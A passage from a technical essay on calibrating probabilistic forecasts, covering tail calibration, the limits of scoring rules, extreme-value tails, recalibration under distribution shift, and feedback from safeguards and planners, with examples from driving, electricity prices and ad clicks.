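Wessel and colleagues also trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The copies had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Some of the regression networks were reasonably calibrated for extreme winds, and others were severely wrong. An engineer who trains one network and checks only CRPS and overall calibration therefore won't know whether its tail is calibrated. Both additions greatly reduced this variation and helped most where the original tail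 was worst, though they could slightly harm a tail that was already good.

### Why scoring rules miss a wrong tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably identify which forecast has the best tail. For any true distribution, a forecast can have a badly wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

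The reason is that a tiny change to a distribution can transform its tail. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a much heavier tail, and mix them in the forecast

F = (1 − λ)G + λH

However small λ is, H eventually dominates the forecast's tail. As before, S(P, Q) is the average penalty of forecast P when outcomes follow Q. Because the score is proper, someone who believed F could not expect to do better by issuing G, so S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F). Splitting both sides into their G and H parts, and using the fact that no forecast beats H when outcomes follow H, gives

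S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

As long as the penalties on the right are finite, the difference in score shrinks to zero with λ, while the tail stays wrong.

A model can score almost as well as the true distribution and still badly underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one in 1,000 comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 10. A model that always forecasts the first distribution has a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of about 0.57, which is only 0.000002 worse than the true distribution's. Yet it underestimates the chance of an outcome above 5 by a factor of about 1,000.

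The logarithmic score would penalize that omission much more, by about 0.04, but it barely penalizes some other errors. If a model divides the probability of a one-in-a-million event by 1,000, its expected logarithmic score rises by only 0.000006.

Allen and colleagues showed that combining several scoring rules does not avoid the result, and scores weighted towards the tail have the same limitation. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that evaluating rare events can take large samples in practice, even when a suitable score exists. Scores can still detect many bad forecasts, but a good score isn't evidence that the tail is right.

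### Judging forecasts only on disasters

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only on disasters that happened rewards alarmism. They mention the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people and led an Italian court to convict six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

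In their simulation, the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ has variance 1/3. A perfect forecaster knows μ, an unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The last column below follows from these definitions, and the other columns are their results.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | Average forecast chance of exceeding 1.64 |
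|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 5% |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 5% |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 81% |

The extremist beats the perfect forecaster when only the top 5% of outcomes count. An outcome of 2 is usually extreme partly by luck, and the average μ for such an outcome is only 0.67. The perfect forecast is therefore centred 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. This happens because μ predicts the outcome only weakly. If μ determined nearly all of the outcome, the perfect forecaster would win even on the extreme cases.

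More generally, suppose someone multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the true density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). If only disasters count, the best strategy is to forecast a disaster every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters aren't penalized for false alarms, because nobody evaluates the forecast when no disaster follows.

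*Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) reports that a model trained with extra weight on extreme cases overestimates their probability everywhere and needs recalibration on separate data. Oversampling examples of harm has much the same effect.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem by putting the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes:

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

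This scoring method counts every case, so a forecast of extreme braking on a quiet road is still penalized. It again ranks the extremist last in the table, but it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting a wrong distribution in statistical tests.

The severity condition of tail calibration also uses only extreme outcomes, but the true distribution always passes it. The occurrence condition uses every case, and the extremist clearly fails it, forecasting a frequency of 81% for extreme outcomes that occur 5% of the time. Both conditions are necessary. When Wessel and colleagues penalized only errors in severity, severity improved but every other measure they used became much worse.

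### Extreme-value tails

To say anything about outcomes larger than those observed, an engineer has to assume a shape for the tail. Extreme-value theory supplies one, the generalized Pareto distribution. For outcomes above a high threshold u,

P(Y > u + x | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks like a power of x. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum.

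The approximation becomes exact as the threshold u rises, provided the rescaled excesses settle into one stable shape. Most textbook distributions meet this condition. It is harder to justify assuming that the observed data are already in the range where the approximation is good, and that the same process produces both moderate excesses and disasters. For example, a car's braking record on dry roads may follow a smooth curve that can't be used to predict a brake failure.

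The shape is also hard to estimate. The table shows the predicted chance of an outcome more than 9.2 above the threshold when 1% of outcomes exceed the threshold and σ = 1.

| Shape ξ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 9.2 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.2 | 54 in a million |

With 100 observed excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1 when the true value is near zero. The same data could therefore be compatible with all three answers, including that the event is impossible.

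With 999 calibration cases, ordinary conformal prediction can give a finite limit that holds 99.9% of the time. For any higher level, its only valid limit is infinite, because it would need a score larger than any in the calibration set. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest scores and use it to estimate the quantile beyond them.

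Because that estimate may be too low, they can use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. If the interval covers the true (1 − α₁) quantile with probability 1 − α₂, a new score falls below its upper end with probability at least

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

For a limit that holds 99.99% of the time, α₁ and α₂ can each be about 0.00005. The method improved coverage in simulations and in one-day-ahead forecasts of flood risk. But the guarantee now requires a valid confidence interval, which requires the tail to have the assumed shape. An infinite limit is useless for planning, but it shows that there are too few data to support a finite limit without that assumption.

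### A recalibration method for chosen outcomes

In May 2025, Allen and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for recalibrating tails. One has appeared since. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, describe what they believe is the first method to correct a finished forecast separately for different ranges of outcomes. It works as follows:

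1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals, such as decelerations below and above 8 m/s².
2. For each interval, take the calibration cases whose outcomes fell there and apply quantile recalibration to the part of the forecast within it. This corrects severity.
3. Multiply each interval's forecast probability by a constant and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Choose the constants so that the average corrected probability of each interval matches its observed frequency. This corrects occurrence.
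4. Join the pieces into one distribution.

For example, if the constants are 1 for ordinary braking and 3 for dangerous braking, a forecast risk of 2% becomes 0.06/(0.98 + 0.06) = 5.8%. The recalibrated forecast is a valid, continuous distribution that satisfies both conditions on every interval in the calibration set, apart from small estimation errors.

Wessel and Allen tested the method on German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. Prices sometimes fall below zero when supply exceeds demand, as they did in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. Calibration error here is the same sum of squared gaps that Kuleshov and colleagues used.

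| Correction | Error, all prices | Error, negative prices | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.061 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.064 | 2.67 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 2.70 |

The original model predicted negative prices about as often as they occurred but exaggerated how negative they would be. Quantile recalibration did not correct this error, but the new method removed most of it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) became 2% worse, and the predicted frequency of negative prices went from 6% too low to 5% too high.

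The method also reduced the error within intervals on ten benchmark datasets, with two kinds of model. On the superconductor dataset, quantile recalibration of a linear model cut the overall error from 0.0056 to 0.0004 but left the average error within intervals at 0.50. Outcome-conditional recalibration reduced that to 0.001. When Wessel and Allen fitted the corrections on separate data, the method still had the lowest error within intervals in 18 of the 20 comparisons.

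However, these intervals were not very extreme. In the benchmarks, each contained a fifth of the outcomes. In the electricity test, each fit used 182 days of hourly prices, of which roughly 80 to 150 would be negative. Wessel and Allen note that every interval needs enough data to estimate its map. The method can't fit a map for an interval that contains no calibration outcomes.

The top interval has no upper end, so it has the same problem as quantile recalibration. Beyond the largest observation, a straight-line map again multiplies the original forecast's tail probabilities by a constant. An engineer could use a generalized Pareto distribution above that point and keep the recalibrated forecast below it. The probability of the worst harms would then depend on the estimate of the distribution's shape parameter, ξ.

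## Does a recalibration still hold when conditions change?

A recalibration map still holds in new conditions if each of the model's forecasts comes true as often as it did in the calibration set. If s is the model's probability for a case and Y is 1 when the event happens, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | s) in use = P(Y = 1 | s) in the calibration set, for every s

The map can stay right even if the mix of forecasts changes. A car on busier roads may get far more forecasts of 20%, and the map will still be right as long as the same share of those forecasts comes true as before. That share can change because the inputs change, the event becomes more or less common, or the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

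### Inputs, base rates and outcomes

Suppose a model forecasts a 10% chance of hard braking on both dry and wet roads, though the true risk is 5% on dry roads and 25% on wet ones. In the calibration set, 90% of these forecasts were made on dry roads, so hard braking followed 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% of them, and the recalibration map changes 10% to 7%. In a rainy month, when half of the forecasts are made on wet roads, the true frequency is 15%, but the map still gives 7%.

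The mix of roads has changed but the risk on each kind of road has not, which makes this a covariate shift. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) calls this kind of shift rather benign, because a classifier that gives the true probability for every input needs no correction. A recalibration map can still need correction, because its only input is the score, which is the same on wet and dry roads.

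Under label shift, the base rate changes but each class looks the same as before. Suppose pedestrians make up 1% of the objects a car's camera detects, and 3% near a school. The odds that an object is a pedestrian rise by a factor of about 3.1 near the school, so an image with a recalibrated pedestrian probability of 20% should get 43% there.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. If a software update makes other cars brake harder, then when the model forecasts a 10% chance of hard braking, it might happen 14% of the time instead of 7%, even though the camera images look the same.

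Only new outcomes can reveal a change of this kind. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee calibration in new conditions from inputs and scores alone. For example, if all the new cases look identical, the event might have a probability of 25% or 75%, and the inputs and scores would be the same either way. Whatever probability the method gives, it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two situations.

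### Tests under changed conditions

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images kept the expected calibration error (ECE) low under weak distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion got stronger. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, though averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks tended to work better.

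With newer image classifiers, temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the images are distorted. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) examined three recent classifiers in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found them underconfident on ordinary images. Temperature scaling worked very well on those images, cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) of one classifier, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the two highest levels of distortion, it raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034.

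The likely reason is that distortion makes a model more confident relative to its accuracy. In an underconfident model, this partly cancels the original error. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence in advance, so it can no longer offset the distortion's effect.

Sometimes the correction makes almost no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that one model's ECE on cloudy satellite images was 0.400 without recalibration and 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clean images.

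Afrin and Shihab tested language models that judge whether an answer is correct. They fitted recalibration maps on one task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarising. The table shows the main experiment, which covered eight judges and 448 transfers between tasks. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
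|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labelled answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labelled answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Recalibrating with sixteen labels from the new task worked better than reusing a map fitted on another task. For four newer judges, whose probabilities were better to begin with, reusing Platt scaling from another task made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average. Platt scaling fitted on the new task lowered the score by the same amount. Each test used only 24 answers, so individual results are noisy.

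A drop in accuracy is a poor indicator that a recalibration map has failed. In the main experiment, the difference in accuracy between the two tasks correlated at only 0.25 with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling, and the confidence interval included zero. When the judges assessed answers from a different model, the correlation fell to 0.09.

Credit-risk forecasts also need current outcomes for recalibration. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), recalibrating with outcomes from the new period removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error. The scores were evidently still useful, but a lender would not have those outcomes when making the loans.

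### Click predictions from one day to the next

Even recent outcomes can be a misleading basis for recalibration. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (CTR is click-through rate), Liu (2026) studied predictions of whether people would click on an advertisement, using 40 million records from ten days in 2014. Liu trained three models on each of two overlapping five-day periods and tested them on the four days after each period. Before each test, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the previous six hours of data, for 48 recalibrations in all.

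Recalibration increased the expected calibration error (ECE) in 16 of the 48 cases. When Liu retrained the models from two other random starting points, it increased the ECE in 14 and 17 cases. In the worst case, Platt scaling roughly doubled the ECE of a logistic regression, from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

The problem was that the model's average error changed between the six-hour slice and the following day. In the worst case, its predictions were too low by 0.0071 on average during the slice but too high by 0.0031 the next day, so the Platt scaling map raised predictions that were already too high. The resulting average error was 0.0071 + 0.0031 = 0.0102, which accounts for most of the final ECE. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since each slice held at least 620,000 records and Platt scaling has only two parameters.

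Liu checked this explanation with a rule that predicts harm whenever removing the slice's average error would increase the average error on the test day. The rule was right in 42 of the 48 cases, compared with 32 for always predicting no harm. It did better in one repeat but barely beat always predicting no harm in the other. An engineer couldn't use the rule in advance because it requires the test day's outcomes.

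Longer slices did harm less often, up to 12 hours. On the test days that allowed a fair comparison, six-hour slices did harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, 12-hour slices in 3 to 5, and 24-hour slices in 9 to 11. The range of hours seems to matter more than the number of records. When Liu kept only about 5% of the 12-hour data, spread over the whole period, the sample retained 88% of the full 12-hour slice's advantage over a one-hour slice. For a car, this would mean calibrating on a few moments from many different drives instead of every moment of one evening.

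Liu also tried skipping recalibration when the model looked well calibrated on the slice, but this did not help on the second training period. The results come from a single dataset, and the errors are about one percentage point or less. Still, ordinary day-to-day differences were enough to produce the errors.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If only the inputs have changed, an engineer can reweight the old calibration cases to resemble the new conditions. Each case with input x gets the weight

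w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Each case is weighted by the likelihood ratio, which is how common its road condition is after the change divided by how common it was before. In the braking example, wet roads went from 10% of moments to 50%, so each wet case gets a weight of 5. Dry roads went from 90% to 50%, so each dry case gets a weight of 0.56. The weighted frequency of hard braking is 0.1 × 5 × 25% + 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% = 15%, which is correct for the rainy month.

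More generally, Afrin and Shihab show that the weighted average loss on the old data equals the expected loss in the new conditions, so a map fitted with these weights is fitted for the right population. This requires three things:

- **The same input must still carry the same risk.** As *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) notes, the weights can restore a conformal guarantee when only the inputs change, but they cannot repair a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.
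- **The old data must include every kind of new case.** No weight can make up for a calibration set without any icy roads.
- **The weights must be right.** In practice the engineer has to estimate them, which adds another source of error.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². With the weights above, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only about 360. The error term in the guarantee of *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) grows in proportion to the largest weight allowed. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason, but a cap leaves the new conditions underrepresented. *CORA* (2026), which presents a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, bases its weights on which app is open and caps them, but does not claim that the capped weights restore the exact guarantee.

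Afrin and Shihab tested reweighting in an artificial setting where only the scores' distribution changed and Platt scaling had the wrong shape. Estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as good as with the true weights. Between real tasks, weighting changed nothing, because a classifier could tell the two tasks' texts apart almost perfectly, which left hardly any overlap to reweight. After capping, the weights were nearly equal and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, so a large effective sample size doesn't prove that reweighting has worked.

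### Correcting the base rate

Under label shift, the engineer can adjust from the old base rate to the new one with the same odds correction used for oversampled harms. This correction raised the pedestrian probability from 20% to 43% near the school. It assumes that both pedestrians and other objects look the same there as elsewhere.

The label shift assumption suits recognition better than forecasting. A pedestrian causes the image, so a change in the number of pedestrians should not change how they look. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that label shift is incoherent for weather forecasts, because today's conditions cause tomorrow's rain. Collision forecasts are similar. If collisions become more common, the roads or the drivers have probably changed, and the engineer needs to know which.

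Tasche explains that knowing the new base rate is not enough to determine the correction. Suppose a model gives half of all cases a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and the overall rate rises from 20% to 30% while the mix of forecasts stays the same. The corrected risks could be 15% and 45%, or 20% and 40%, since both pairs average 30%.

The engineer can partially check what changed by looking at the mix of forecasts. Under label shift, where only the base rate changes, about 53% of cases would now get the higher forecast. The actual share is different, so the engineer can rule out label shift here.

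Some methods estimate the new base rate from unlabelled scores. One such method helped in Afrin and Shihab's artificial test of label shift, but it made 49% of the transfers between real tasks worse.

### Recalibrating during use

Online recalibration updates the correction as outcomes arrive, so it can be used without knowing what kind of change has occurred. In each round, the model gives a forecast, the method corrects it, and then the outcome becomes known.

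Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, worked out how many rounds this takes. Their method is meant to achieve two things on average over the sequence:

- a calibration error of at most ε, and
- a squared error at most ε² worse than that of the original forecasts.

There is a proof that about ε⁻³ rounds are enough and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Earlier methods needed about ε⁻⁸ and then ε⁻⁴. For ε = 0.01, the new bound is on the order of a million rounds.

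In one experiment, a network classified 2,000 pictures of cats and dogs, shuffled and replayed 100 times to make 200,000 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers began flipping 20% of the labels at random, which changed the relation between pictures and labels. Online recalibration reduced the calibration error over the whole sequence from 0.154 to 0.012.

The guarantee holds wherever the outcomes come from, even if they depend on all the earlier forecasts, as long as they don't depend on the current one, which the method chooses partly at random. This is how the method avoids Oakes's counterexample, in which the chance of rain depends on the current forecast. The condition could fail on the road if another driver reacts to something the car does because of its current forecast.

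The guarantee covers an average over a million rounds, so it barely constrains any single forecast. A forecast of 0% just before a fatal collision adds at most one millionth to the calibration error. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows 10,000 completely wrong forecasts in a row, which is about 17 minutes at ten forecasts a second. The method also uses only past outcomes, so a collision can improve only later forecasts.

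### Harms that a safeguard prevents

A safeguard that works prevents the outcomes needed to recalibrate the forecasts it relies on. Suppose a car brakes whenever its forecast risk of a collision is above 5%. At 1,000 moments it correctly forecasts a 10% risk, so there would be about 100 collisions without braking. Braking prevents 95 of them. If an engineer recalibrates on the five collisions left in those 1,000 moments, the 10% forecast will become 0.5%, and the car will stop braking at such moments. There will then be about 100 collisions in the next 1,000, and the next recalibration will raise the forecast back to 10%.

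*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the term outcome performativity for cases where the outcome depends on both the situation and the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the danger this poses in hospitals, where retraining on patients whom an intervention has helped can make a model underestimate the risk for patients who don't receive it. It also warns that repeated retraining can make a model swing back and forth.

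Both figures in the braking example are correct, but they measure different risks. The risk with the safeguard active is 0.5%, and a certificate for the whole system can use that figure. The risk if the car did not brake is 10%, and the safeguard needs that figure to decide whether to brake.

The engineer can't recover the 10% by leaving out the moments when the car braked, because no moments with a forecast above 5% would remain. The engineer could switch off the safeguard in a random 1% of cases and give each of those a weight of 100. That may be acceptable in a simulator or for a minor harm, but not for collisions on public roads. The alternative is to simulate what would have happened without braking, but then the recalibration can be no more accurate than the simulator.

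*Performative Risk Control* (2025) proposes recalibrating in small steps, with a guarantee on the loss at each step even though the decisions affect the outcomes. Its experiments concern credit defaults. This kind of method controls the loss that occurs with the decisions in force, so it helps with the 0.5% but not with the 10%.

### Policies optimised against the model

A system that plans with a recalibrated model will tend to find the model's remaining errors. Suppose a car's model forecasts a risk of 1%, which is correct on average across the moments that get this forecast. In 99% of those moments the true risk is 0.5%, but in the other 1%, when the car is following a lorry very closely, it is 50%. Following closely saves fuel, so a planner that minimises fuel use while keeping the forecast risk at 1% or less will follow lorries closely more often. If such moments come to make up half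 of all those with a 1% forecast, the true risk in that group averages about 25%.

This is covariate shift again, but the planner has caused it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such changes as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment, and gives the example of borrowers who alter their finances to get a better credit score. A planner can search far more thoroughly than a borrower. Reweighting would be difficult here because half of the weight would fall on the 1% of cases involving a lorry.

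Having few calibration cases makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner can choose between one common manoeuvre, with 10,000 calibration cases and a true risk of 1%, and 1,000 unusual ones, each with 20 cases and a true risk of 5%. The estimates for the unusual manoeuvres are right on average, but by chance about 360 of them will have no recorded harm and so an estimated risk of zero. A planner that minimises estimated risk will pick one of these, although its true risk is five times that of the common manoeuvre.

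One remedy is for the planner to use an upper confidence limit on the risk of harm instead of the estimate. For an unusual manoeuvre with 20 cases and no harm, the 95% limit is 14%, compared with about 1.2% for the common manoeuvre, so the planner chooses the common one. If the limits must hold for all 1,000 unusual manoeuvres at once, each must rise to about 39%. The planner will then avoid all unfamiliar manoeuvres, including those that are safer.

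Another remedy is to recalibrate on data from the new policy, as Malik and colleagues do in their training loop. This corrects an error only after the policy has visited the states where the model is too optimistic, and the next policy may reach other such states. Where these errors could cause serious harm, the visits would have to take place in a simulator or on a test track.
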